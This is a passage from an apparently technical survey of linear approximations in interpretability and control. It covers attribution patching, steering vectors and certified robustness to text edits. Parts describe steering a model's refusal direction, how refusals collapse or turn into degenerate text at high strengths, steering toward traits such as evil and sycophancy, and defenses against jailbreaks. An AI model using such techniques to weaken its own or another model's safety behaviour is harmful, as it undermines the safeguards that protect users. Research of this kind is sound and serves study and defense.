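Deleting words can also leave unnatural fragments, a problem unrelated to additivity. Mihaila and colleagues give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". The model's output on such fragments, like its output on the masked prompts that Qin and colleagues used, may be weak evidence of how it handles normal text.

LIME-LLM keeps the masks but has a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) fill the gaps with new words. The remaining words must stay unchanged. For half of the 20 masks per text, the language model is told to choose words that preserve the classifier's original label, and for the other half it is told to choose words that change it. The method then fits a weighted sum, as LIME does.

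The researchers tested it on a BERT classifier with 50 texts from each of three datasets. Human annotators had marked the words that justified each label, and the researchers used AUROC to score how well each explanation's ranking separated these words from the rest. For comparison, they included Integrated Gradients, which requires access to the network and averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

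| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report improvements over LIME of 34% to 135% and attribute LIME's low grammar score, 0.255, to broken sentences that provide no signal. But an explanation with no signal would score 0.5. LIME's lower score means that it mostly ranked the words in the opposite order from the annotators, and reversing its rankings would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's score.

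A sign error could explain this. By default, LIME's standard software explains class 1, which in the grammar dataset means "acceptable", but all the test sentences were unacceptable. In the film reviews, where the classes were balanced, such an error would largely cancel out and leave a score near 0.5. The published scores can't confirm the error, but they make the 135% improvement poor evidence about broken text. The smaller gains over SHAP, which also deletes words, are better evidence.

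Agreement with people is also an imperfect test, because a classifier may rely on words that no person would mark. LIME-LLM has a particular advantage on this test because Claude can identify words that usually carry sentiment or break a grammatical rule, and it chooses the replacements based on a target label. The resulting coefficients could partly reflect how Claude interprets the text instead of how BERT does.

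### Explanations based on the model's own reasons

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) avoid broken text by leaving the input text unchanged. They ask a language model to classify the text, state a probability, and list the factors behind the decision with a weight for each. They condense the list to five factors, change the weights slightly at random, and ask the model for a new probability given the changed weights. They then fit a linear function from the weights to the stated probabilities.

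The size of the changes matters. Small ones drown in the randomness of the answers, while large ones reach regions where the relation curves. Chen and colleagues estimate the total error for changes of up to δ as

error(δ) = ‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + σ²/(nδᵈ)

where H is the estimated curvature, σ² the noise, n the number of queries and d the number of factors. The error is smallest at

δ* = (9dσ² / (n‖H‖²))^(1/(4 + d))

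so a more curved relation calls for smaller changes. Researchers who add steering vectors to activations face a similar question about how far a linear approximation holds.

Across four commercial models and three datasets, the average R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, so the linear fit left most of the variation in the stated probabilities unexplained. Chen and colleagues note that the fit was better where the model was uncertain. Near 0% or 100%, the probabilities hardly move, so the weights have little variation to explain.

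In a more demanding test, they used a language model to rewrite the texts to reflect changed weights. The model under study then output new weights and a new probability for each rewritten text, and they checked whether the original fit could predict that probability from the new weights. The average squared error was lower than with LIME in every setting. SHAP did slightly better in two settings, both with film reviews, but its errors varied more.

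This shows some consistency between a model's stated reasons and its stated probabilities. It doesn't show that the reasons caused the classification, because a model could consistently cite factors that played no part in producing its answers. Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The comparison also favors LAMP, because LAMP's inputs come from the same model that states the probability.

### Gradients in place of real interventions

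Researchers also use linear approximations to find the parts of a network that cause a behavior. The direct method, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt while replacing a component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt. If a is the original activation, a + δ the replacement and M an output score, such as the gap between the logits of two answers, the true effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

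Each replacement requires another run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B 2.7 billion separate neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. It is the first-order Taylor approximation again, so the error is

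Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and Φ(δ) stands for all higher-order terms. The replacement is usually a large step, often from one stable region to another. Like Liu and Chu's bound, attribution patching can therefore predict almost no effect on an activation plateau even if the replacement changes the answer.

An early comparison found large errors. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated with true effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The R² was only 0.27, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation (here √0.27, or about 0.52) times the ratio of the two spreads, so the estimates and the true effects were spread about equally widely. This suggests that the low slope mostly reflects how poorly they matched,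 rather than the twofold overestimation that Syed and colleagues inferred from it. They did find overestimates among a few outliers, where the effect leveled off as the activation moved toward its replacement.

Even so, the estimates were good enough to find most of the connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and the method did better overall than a slower one that makes real replacements. Finding these connections only requires ranking them above the others. However, attribution patching fails completely if M measures how far the output distribution has moved from the original. That distance is at its minimum of zero at the starting point, so the gradient there is zero for every component.

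### Saturated attention and canceling effects

Kramár and colleagues traced many missed components to saturated attention. Suppose that two tokens compete for attention and one has 99% of the weight. The slope of softmax there is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. A replacement that lowers this token's score by 9.19 relative to the other's reduces its weight to 1%, a change of −0.98. The gradient predicts

0.0099 × (−9.19) ≈ −0.09

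which is less than a tenth of the true change. Their remedy is to recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this costs less than two additional runs.

Other components go unnoticed because they have a direct effect on the output and an indirect effect through later layers that nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives an estimate of −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to 0.01. To reveal such components, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

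Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that corrections near the replaced component aren't enough, because most of the error comes from the network's later response. In three models, the curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore calculate the quadratic term for the whole remaining network and add it to the estimate:

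corrected estimate = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Computing the correction takes only one more backward pass because it doesn't require the full matrix H. For large replacements, dividing the path into K steps and applying the correction at each step reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. In the fact task, it completes a factual statement.

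| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction removes more than 80% of the error on the name task in two of the three models. In Pythia, a single step makes the estimates much worse because the replacement is so large that the higher-order terms dominate. On the fact task, even five steps hardly help, which is surprising because adding up the gradient along the whole path must give the true effect with enough steps. In a smaller Gemma model, five corrected steps and ten plain gradient steps both left an error of about 41% on this task. Perhaps the output jumps within a short stretch of the path that both methods missed,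 or the estimates and the measured effects differ for some other reason.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign, the size of the quadratic term relative to the original estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The score is therefore better for choosing which estimates to recheck than which to discard.

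### Calibrating with a few exact measurements

A few real replacements can also reveal errors that many components share. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Its method measures a small, varied sample of components exactly, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for the unmeasured components. The remaining exact measurements are used on the components with the largest estimated effects.

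With 256 exact measurements in Gemma-2-9B layers of 14,336 neurons, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was spent only on checking the largest estimates. The sample used to calculate the shift has to be representative, since calculating it from the components with the largest estimates usually increased the error.

The method can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct the component's average effect on new ones. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% compared with uncorrected attribution patching, a weaker baseline than the one used for single prompts. On the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. The correction improves an average only if the estimated error has the same sign as the true error and is less than twice as large, which may not be the case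 when the earlier measurements are unrepresentative.

### A matrix that is exact at one input

Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, describes a linear representation of a transformer with almost no error. Many operations in a transformer have the form A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that itself depends on the input. In attention, for instance, A(x) contains the attention weights. Golden runs the model on a prompt x*, freezes every such A at the value it had in that run, and differentiates what remains. The result is the "detached Jacobian", one matrix Jᵢ for each input token, and together they reproduce the model's final vector:

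y* = Σ Jᵢ(x*) · xᵢ*

In 64-bit arithmetic, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³ in models with up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian, which includes the changes in A, doesn't reproduce the output this way.

Such accuracy at a single point is no evidence of local linearity. Any function of one number can be written as

f(x) = (f(x)/x) · x, for x ≠ 0

If we compute the factor f(x)/x at a nonzero input x* and hold it fixed, we get a linear function that matches f exactly at x*, however irregular f is, but can be far off nearby. For example, suppose f is 0 below x = 2 and 1 from there on. At x* = 2 the factor is 0.5, so the linear function gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. At x = 1.999 it gives 0.9995, while the true value is 0.

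The same problem occurs with normalization inside a transformer. Doubling a vector before normalization leaves the result almost unchanged, because the divisor doubles too, but if the divisor is frozen, the result doubles. Activation functions cause smaller errors. For Swish, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), freezing the factor 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) at x* = 2 gives a slope of about 0.881. The true slope there is 1.091, so the frozen version predicts only about four fifths of the effect of a small change.

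Golden states that the matrices are valid only for the prompt that produced them. In a network that is exactly linear within each polytope, the same matrix applies to every input in a polytope, but transformers require a new set of matrices for every prompt.

The matrices can still help describe a single computation. Golden found that a few directions in each matrix account for most of its effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" on the input side and plausible next words such as "most" on the output side. The term Jᵢxᵢ* gives a token's share of the output with all attention weights held fixed. Deleting the token would change those weights, so its share can differ greatly from the effect of deleting it.

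### Checking an explanation

The most basic check of a linear surrogate is to test it on changes that were not used to fit it. In the "not bad" example, the version of LIME that ignored the empty text reproduced three scores perfectly but predicted −3.5 for the empty text, where the true score is 0. The test changes should resemble the ones the user cares about. If the user wants to know which word to replace in a prompt, how well the surrogate predicts the effects of one- and two-word edits matters more than its R² over texts with half their words missing.

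Rerunning the explanation with new random masks shows whether the ranking of the words depends on chance. Over 30 reruns, Mihaila and colleagues obtained confidence intervals of at most ±0.003 for LIME's scores, but those scores are averages over whole datasets, so the explanations of individual texts could have varied much more.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, test a different kind of stability. They keep only the words that an explanation ranks highest, add back up to r of the others at random, and record how often the prediction stays the same. To estimate this rate to within ε with confidence 1 − η, they need

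N ≥ ln(2/η) / (2ε²)

random additions. An error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738. If the prediction never changes, 59 are enough to conclude with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95%, as with phrasings of a harmful request, though rare flips remain possible.

With image classifiers, this test separated LIME and SHAP from methods based on gradients and from a random choice of features. With RoBERTa, a language model that classified tweets, the differences were much less clear. High stability can also have a trivial cause, since even randomly chosen words will look like a stable explanation if a classifier gives the same label to almost any part of a text.

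The strongest check is to make the change and measure its effect. For a refusal, this means replacing the explanation's top-ranked word and comparing the effect with that of replacing a control word, much as Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita did. For components inside a network, Kramár and colleagues recommend actual activation patching for the candidates with the largest estimated effects. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to set a statistical limit on how large a missed effect is likely to be.

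## Steering vectors and how far they can be pushed

Researchers use linear approximations to control models as well as to explain them. They add a steering vector to a model's activations as it runs to shift its behavior, for example toward refusal or a more cheerful tone. The method takes little compute and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Like attribution patching, it relies on the output responding simply to changes in activations, but the changes in steering are usually large.

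### Building a steering vector

Most steering vectors, like the refusal direction, are the difference between two averages. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for short-sightedness. A prompt offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. The model reads it twice, once with the short-sighted answer appended and once with the patient one, and Braun records the residual stream at the letter of the answer. If xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two activations for the i-th of N prompts, the steering vector is

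v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻)

To steer the model on a new prompt, one replaces the activation x at the same layer with

x + a·v

where a is the strength. A strength of 1 adds the full average difference, and a negative strength pushes the other way. In Llama 2 7B, 150 pairs of prompts were enough for most behaviors. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500 pairs.

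A vector can be stable in this sense and still steer badly. The simple account of steering assumes that a single direction works for all prompts and that the effect grows in proportion to the strength. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. For example, suppose each unit of strength raises the score for the desired answer by 2 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The effect is proportional to strength on every prompt, and the average score rises by 0.8 per unit, but the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on 40% of prompts.

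### One direction for every prompt

Braun tested steering on 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B, using 500 new multiple-choice questions for each, and measured how much it changed the logit gap between the answer that shows the behavior and the one that doesn't. Steering worked well for some behaviors, but for others the vector moved the gap the wrong way on many questions.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviors would respond. One was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ and the steering vector. The other was how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. If their projections onto it have means m⁺ and m⁻ and standard deviations s⁺ and s⁻, the separation is

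d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

Higher agreement and clearer separation went with larger effects. Higher agreement also went with fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

Some of the link between agreement and effect size may reflect the length of the vector. If the individual differences all have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of 0.25 with each other, their mean has length √0.25, or 0.5. At the same strength, this vector pushes half as far as one built from identical differences. But a shorter push doesn't explain why answers move the wrong way, so that result is better evidence that the direction fits some prompts badly.

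Braun also built vectors from seven styles of training prompt. The vectors for the same behavior pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a behavior doesn't seem to have one correct direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight line is a poor approximation of the model's representation of a behavior. The evidence consists of correlations in one model that answered with a single token, and it doesn't rule out that some datasets were just noisier than others.

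### The linearity radius

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, asks how large the strength can be before the effect stops being proportional to it. Let L(a) be the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, at strength a. Along the steering direction, the loss has a first derivative g (its slope), a second derivative h (its curvature) and a third derivative t, all taken at a = 0. The Taylor expansion up to the cubic term is

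L(a) − L(0) ≈ g·a + (h/2)·a² + (t/6)·a³

The linear reading keeps only g·a. To find where it fails, let the other two terms together reach a fraction τ of the linear one. In the worst case they have the same sign, so we add their sizes:

(|h|/2)·a² + (|t|/6)·a³ = τ·|g|·a

Dividing by a leaves a quadratic equation:

(|t|/6)·a² + (|h|/2)·a = τ·|g|

Its positive solution is the linearity radius:

a* = (3/|t|) · (√(h²/4 + 2τ|g||t|/3) − |h|/2)

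With g = 1, h = 2, t = 3 and τ = 0.5, the equation becomes 0.5a² + a = 0.5, and the radius is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. At that strength, the linear term is about 0.41, and the quadratic and cubic terms together add half that amount. At a strength of 1, the linear term gives a change of 1, but the full cubic gives 2.5.

The radius can be too small when the quadratic and cubic terms partly cancel. If h were −2 instead of 2, for example, the correction would stay within half the linear term up to a strength of about 2.41. The radius can also be too large, because its formula omits derivatives above the third.

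The post's author tested the formula on eight models with at most 3 billion parameters, including two that aren't transformers. The test used 120 inputs per model, seven ways of finding directions and a random direction for comparison. The correlation between the predicted and measured radius ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across the models. At the usual strength of 1, the effect was no longer proportional on 52% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, layer and method, with a median of 92% across these combinations.

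That percentage depends on how researchers scale their vectors and which output they measure. Doubling the length of v halves the radius, so a strength of 1 has no fixed meaning. As an example of the effect of the output, if steering raises the logit gap between the right token and its only rival by exactly a, starting from a tie, the loss has g = −0.5, h = 0.25 and t = 0, which gives a radius of 2 at τ = 0.5. A push of 3 then fails the test even though the logit gap grew in exact proportion to the push. Nonlinearity in the loss is therefore weak evidence of irregular behavior inside the network.

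### Success far beyond the radius

The post also reports a case in which setting the steering strength to the linearity radius made the results worse. The task was to make a model forget dangerous knowledge without losing its general abilities. The standard method, which pushes along ten directions with a large fixed strength, met both goals. At every tolerance tried, using the radius instead removed less of the knowledge and lowered general abilities below the required minimum. Surprisingly, the weaker setting did more damage to general abilities, and the post doesn't explain why.

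The steering strength that worked was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. The next strength tested, about eight times larger, damaged the model's general abilities too much. There was a useful range of strengths, but the radius didn't predict where it was.

Steering can still work at strengths where the linear approximation fails, but its effects become harder to predict. Within the radius where the approximation holds, the effect at one strength gives a fair estimate of the effect at half or twice that strength. Beyond it, each strength needs its own test, because a larger push may do more, do nothing or reverse the effect. Side effects become just as hard to predict. A harmless result at one strength is little evidence that the next will be harmless, and there is no reason to expect the side effects of two vectors used together to equal the sum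 of their separate side effects.

Another experiment steered a chat model toward three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and adapted the steering strength to each prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the adaptive strength beat the strongest fixed strength in both effect and coherence on 37 of 45 prompts. With a small Mistral model as the judge, it did so on only 21. The strongest fixed strength is also a weak baseline, since very strong steering tends to make text incoherent. A comparison with the best fixed strength would be more informative.

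### Why probabilities rise and then fall

Some departures from proportionality follow from softmax alone. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, study a simplified model in which every logit changes exactly in proportion to the strength. If the logit of token i rises by mᵢ per unit of strength, its probability pᵢ obeys

d(ln pᵢ)/da = mᵢ − m̄, where m̄ = Σ pⱼ mⱼ

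The average m̄ increases with the strength, because probability moves toward the tokens whose logits rise fastest. A token becomes more likely until m̄ exceeds its mᵢ, and then less likely. Only the tokens with the highest mᵢ keep becoming more likely.

Suppose a reply can begin with "Sure", "Perhaps" or "Sorry". Their logits start at 3, 1 and −1 and rise by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of steering strength.

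| Strength | Sure | Perhaps | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |

The first unit of steering strength adds 7 percentage points to "Sorry", and the third adds 33. "Perhaps" rises at first and then falls back to where it started.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern in their simplified model, and that tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens that belong to it. The peaks also shift from prompt to prompt, so no single strength is best for every prompt. They unrealistically assume that each text contains only one concept, but they also tested their predictions on eleven language models and found support for them.

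Another of their theorems concerns side effects. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarizes it as showing that the change in the average loss on the training data has no first-order term. Intuitively, a perfectly trained model is already at a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. For small steering strengths, the damage therefore grows with the square of the strength, while the intended effect grows in proportion to it. Halving a small strength keeps half of the benefit and a quarter of the damage. Extrapolating side effects linearly from a test at low strength will therefore underestimate them at higher strengths.

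Adding a vector to an activation changes both its angle and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separate these two changes and find that the angle carries most of the information about a concept, although length matters too. The change in angle levels off as the added vector gets longer. A vector perpendicular to the activation and equally long turns it by 45°, and one twice as long turns it by 63°. No perpendicular vector can turn it by more than 90°.

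### Dose-response curves for refusal

Steering a model toward refusal also makes it refuse harmless requests. Joad and colleagues measured how often Gemma 2 9B refused harmful and harmless prompts at several steering strengths. They used 100 prompts of each kind, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. The table compares two of their eleven directions, one derived from unsafe requests and one from incomplete requests.

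| Strength | Unsafe requests: harmful / harmless prompts refused | Incomplete requests: harmful / harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% / 25% | 94% / 20% |
| 30 | 97% / 59% | 92% / 38% |
| 60 | 100% / 99% | 94% / 47% |
| 100 | 100% / 100% | 98% / 88% |

At a strength of 100, both directions make the model refuse nearly everything. But at 60, the direction from unsafe requests makes it refuse almost all harmless prompts, while the other direction makes it refuse fewer than half. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that their directions behave almost identically only at high strengths. Selectivity, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts, also disappears as the strength grows. For the direction from unsafe requests, it falls from 70 percentage points to 38, then 1, then 0.

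The left end of these curves is harder to interpret. Refusals of harmless prompts should start at 50%, so the values of 20% and 25% would mean that mild steering toward refusal reduced false refusals. But the actual starting rate may not have been 50%. In the corresponding table for Llama 3 8B, the unsteered model refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones, although the design implies 50% for both.

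Steering strengths are not comparable between models. Joad and colleagues used 100 for Gemma, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama to reach nearly complete refusal. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, steering worked best on Gemma at a strength of 2,000, while some vectors degraded Qwen's output at 500. The size of the effect also differs between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports large increases in refusal for Llama models, moderate ones for Qwen and smaller ones for Gemma.

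Refusal rates can also collapse at high steering strengths. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that refusals of unsafe requests in two small Qwen3 models rose to a peak at a strength of 0.3 to 0.5, then fell to nearly zero at higher strengths. The peak refusal rate was 90% to 95% in the model with 4 billion parameters and 40% to 77% in the one with 1.7 billion.

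A low refusal rate at such strengths doesn't necessarily mean that the model complied. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared an independent judge with a scorer that searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". At the highest strength tested, the two agreed on only half of the replies. Many of the replies were meaningless repetition, which the scorer didn't count as refusal because it contained no refusal phrase.

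Normalization helps explain the repetition. Later layers normalize their inputs, which limits how much each layer can add to the residual stream. A large enough steering vector outweighs everything else in the stream, and after the final normalization only its direction remains. The next-token probabilities then hardly depend on the prompt or the text generated so far, so greedy decoding keeps picking the same token.

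### Removing the sharpest part of the vector

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the unreliability of steering to a small part of the vector. They choose a first token that signals the desired behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and calculate how the loss on that token curves as the steering vector changes. They then subtract the part of the vector that lies along the 15 "sharpest" directions, where the loss curves most.

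That part contains only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector points almost the same way as the original. It can still account for most of the curvature. Suppose that 4% of the squared length lies in directions with a curvature of 100 and the rest in directions with a curvature of 1. The curvature along the whole vector is

0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 1 = 4.96

and removing the sharp part reduces it to 1. If the slope stays the same and the third derivative is negligible, the linearity radius becomes about five times as large.

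In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the cleaned vectors steered open-ended text better than the originals in all 25 settings tested. This is the study's strongest result because it covers whole replies, not just the first token.

The claim that sharp directions reverse the intended behavior is less well supported. Azizi and colleagues steered with only the sharp part and report reversals in all 36 conditions, on 53% to 100% of inputs. A rate of 53% is close to what random noise would produce. They count an input as reversed whenever the undesired token is more probable than the desired one, even if steering narrowed the gap. They also report that on three of the four tasks the full vector pointed the wrong way at most layers, so it isn't surprising that the sharp part did too.

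### Predicting where steering will work

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test to run before any steering. The Linear Accessibility Profile consists of three measurements at every layer:

- Linear accuracy is how often the layer's provisional prediction, read with the logit lens, is already the right next token.
- The probe gap is how much the accuracy improves when a small trained network first corrects the activation.
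- Perturbation sensitivity is how strongly the logits respond to a small random change in the activation.

The trained network and the logit lens together distinguish three cases. If even the trained network can't recover the answer, the layer doesn't yet represent the concept, and no steering method can work there. If the network succeeds but the logit lens fails, the concept is present in a form the output matrix can't decode. Steering with a difference of averages then fails, though a nonlinear method might work. If the logit lens succeeds, simple steering should work.

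Billa tested this on 24 pairs of alternatives, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, a concept's highest linear accuracy correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Concepts that scored near zero on both measures raised this correlation. Among the 9 to 14 concepts per model with a linear accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

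The profile also helps researchers choose a layer. They often steer in the middle of the network, but in Gemma 2 2B linear accuracy was zero there. Adding a vector from London to Paris at layer 13 didn't change the model's completions. Adding it at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Being able to detect a concept at a layer does not guarantee that steering will work there. Billa's trained classifier could tell the groups apart with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including those where steering had no effect. This is compatible with Braun's finding that separation predicts steering success, because Braun compared behaviors at one layer and measured separation along the steering vector itself, while Billa's classifier could use any direction in a 2,304-dimensional space.

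Billa measures perturbation sensitivity as

λ = average of ‖f(x + εu) − f(x)‖ / ε

over ten random directions u of length 1, where f gives the logits and ε is 1% of the activation's length. Layers with higher sensitivity had smaller steering effects, with correlations of −0.73 to −0.99 for five kinds of task. Billa interprets high sensitivity as a sign of an unstable representation and links it to 10% to 27% of the failures.

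This interpretation is uncertain because depth could explain much of the pattern. On arithmetic, for example, sensitivity fell steadily from layer 18 to layer 24 while linear accuracy mostly rose. Billa corrects for depth when analyzing linear accuracy but reports no correction for sensitivity. Sensitivity also measures the response's slope, not its curvature, so a steep response can still be proportional to the push.

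In Billa's data, the disruption to Gemma 2 2B's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts correlated at 0.96 with the length of the steering vector. Length therefore predicted the side effects almost by itself, whatever the concept. But a long vector didn't guarantee a large change in the target probability. Among vectors with similar side effects, some changed it three times as much as others.

### Many local regions instead of one direction

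If one direction doesn't fit all prompts, the steering vector could depend on where an activation starts. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, uses the days of the week as an example of a concept that forms a loop in activation space. If the days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, Monday and Thursday would be 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them would be 22% of the radius from the center, far from any day. The vector from Monday to Tuesday would also point the wrong way for going from Thursday to Friday. Goodfire therefore steers along the curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) also uses curved paths and reports that they help most where the activations form a strongly curved surface.

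Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replace the single direction with thousands of local regions. They fit a statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers to 100 million activations. It describes an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the region's center, the columns of Wₖ are the ten main directions of variation within the region, and z gives the position along them. Some regions contain one word in various contexts, while others cover a broad theme such as film genres. Related regions tend to be neighbors, so a complex concept such as emotion can extend over several of them.

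To steer, the researchers move the activation part of the way toward a region's center:

x → (1 − a)·x + a·μₖ, with a between 0 and 1

This is the same as adding a·(μₖ − x), so the direction of the push differs from prompt to prompt. The push also can't overshoot, because it ends at the center when a = 1. But a full push erases whatever the original activation contained at that position.

Shafran and colleagues compared this with steering along sparse-autoencoder features and along differences of averages. A language model rated how well each text matched the target concept and how fluent it was. The median score with regions was about twice as high in Gemma 2 2B and about a third higher in Llama 3.1 8B, although the method did less well at one of the two Llama layers. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than any of these three methods.

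The comparison shows that regions are good targets for steering, but it doesn't test whether they make steering more reliable across prompts, because every text began with the same three words, "I think that". Each region's score came from the best of 15 strengths, so the experiment doesn't show how easy it would be to choose a good strength in advance.

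## Certified robustness to text edits

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's decision stays the same for every edit within some limit. It covers edits that nobody has tried, including the adversarial suffixes that random testing almost never finds. The certified radius is the largest number of edits for which the proof holds.

Certificates differ in what they assume. Bound propagation needs access to the model's weights but makes no assumption about how smoothly the model behaves. Randomized smoothing makes no such assumption either, and it doesn't need the weights, because it replaces the model with a smoother one that takes a vote over the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input. SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), assumes that changing a few characters makes the attack fail.

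### Bounds that loosen with depth

Bound propagation starts with a region that contains every allowed input and follows it through the network layer by layer. For each internal value, it calculates linear functions that bound the value from above and below. If the lower bound on the top answer's logit is above the upper bound on every other answer's logit, no input in the region can change the decision.

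Every nonlinear step adds some slack to the bounds. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, x), where x can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The lowest straight line that stays above this function on the whole interval is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 the line gives 0.5, but the true output is 0. The next layer's bounds have to cover the outputs in this gap, even though they never occur, and they add slack of their own. The bounds remain valid, but after many layers they can be too wide to prove anything.

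Text adds a further difficulty because, to cover word replacements, the region usually has to contain the embeddings of all the allowed words, and so also contains countless vectors that belong to no word. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, note that such methods often need adapting to new kinds of layers and typically work only for smaller models. People who can access a model only through a commercial service can't use these methods either.

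### A certificate from deleted words

Randomized smoothing avoids these problems by treating the model as a black box, so it works with any text classifier. It deletes each word of the input independently with probability p, records the classifier's label for the remaining words, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier outputs the most frequent label.

Let m be the winning label's share of the votes, and suppose that somebody replaces r words of the input. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of these words. The copies of the original and the edited text then have exactly the same distribution, and so do the votes. In the remaining cases, every vote could switch to another label. The new share m′ therefore satisfies

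m′ ≥ m − (1 − pʳ)

With m = 0.95 and p = 0.9, five replacements leave a share of at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.590) = 0.540, which is a majority. With six, the lower bound falls to 0.481, so the certificate covers five replacements but not six. Six replacements may still leave the label unchanged, but the vote share doesn't guarantee it.

The proof doesn't depend on any property of the classifier, whose label may change when a single word changes. The vote is smoother because each word can influence only the copies that keep it, which here are a tenth of the total.

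Similar reasoning works for other edits. If an edit inserts r words, the deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ, which leaves a copy of the original text, so m′ ≥ pʳ·m. If an edit removes r words, the edited text produces the same copies as the original does when the deletion removes those words, so m′ ≥ 1 − (1 − m)/pʳ. In the example, the certificate covers up to 6 insertions or 21 removals. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for any mixture of the three kinds of edit. Replacements are the worst case in that formula, so a radius of five holds for every combination of up to five edits.

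The drawback is that the classifier sees only about a tenth of the text. The table shows the trade-off for a 200-word text if the vote share could stay at 95%.

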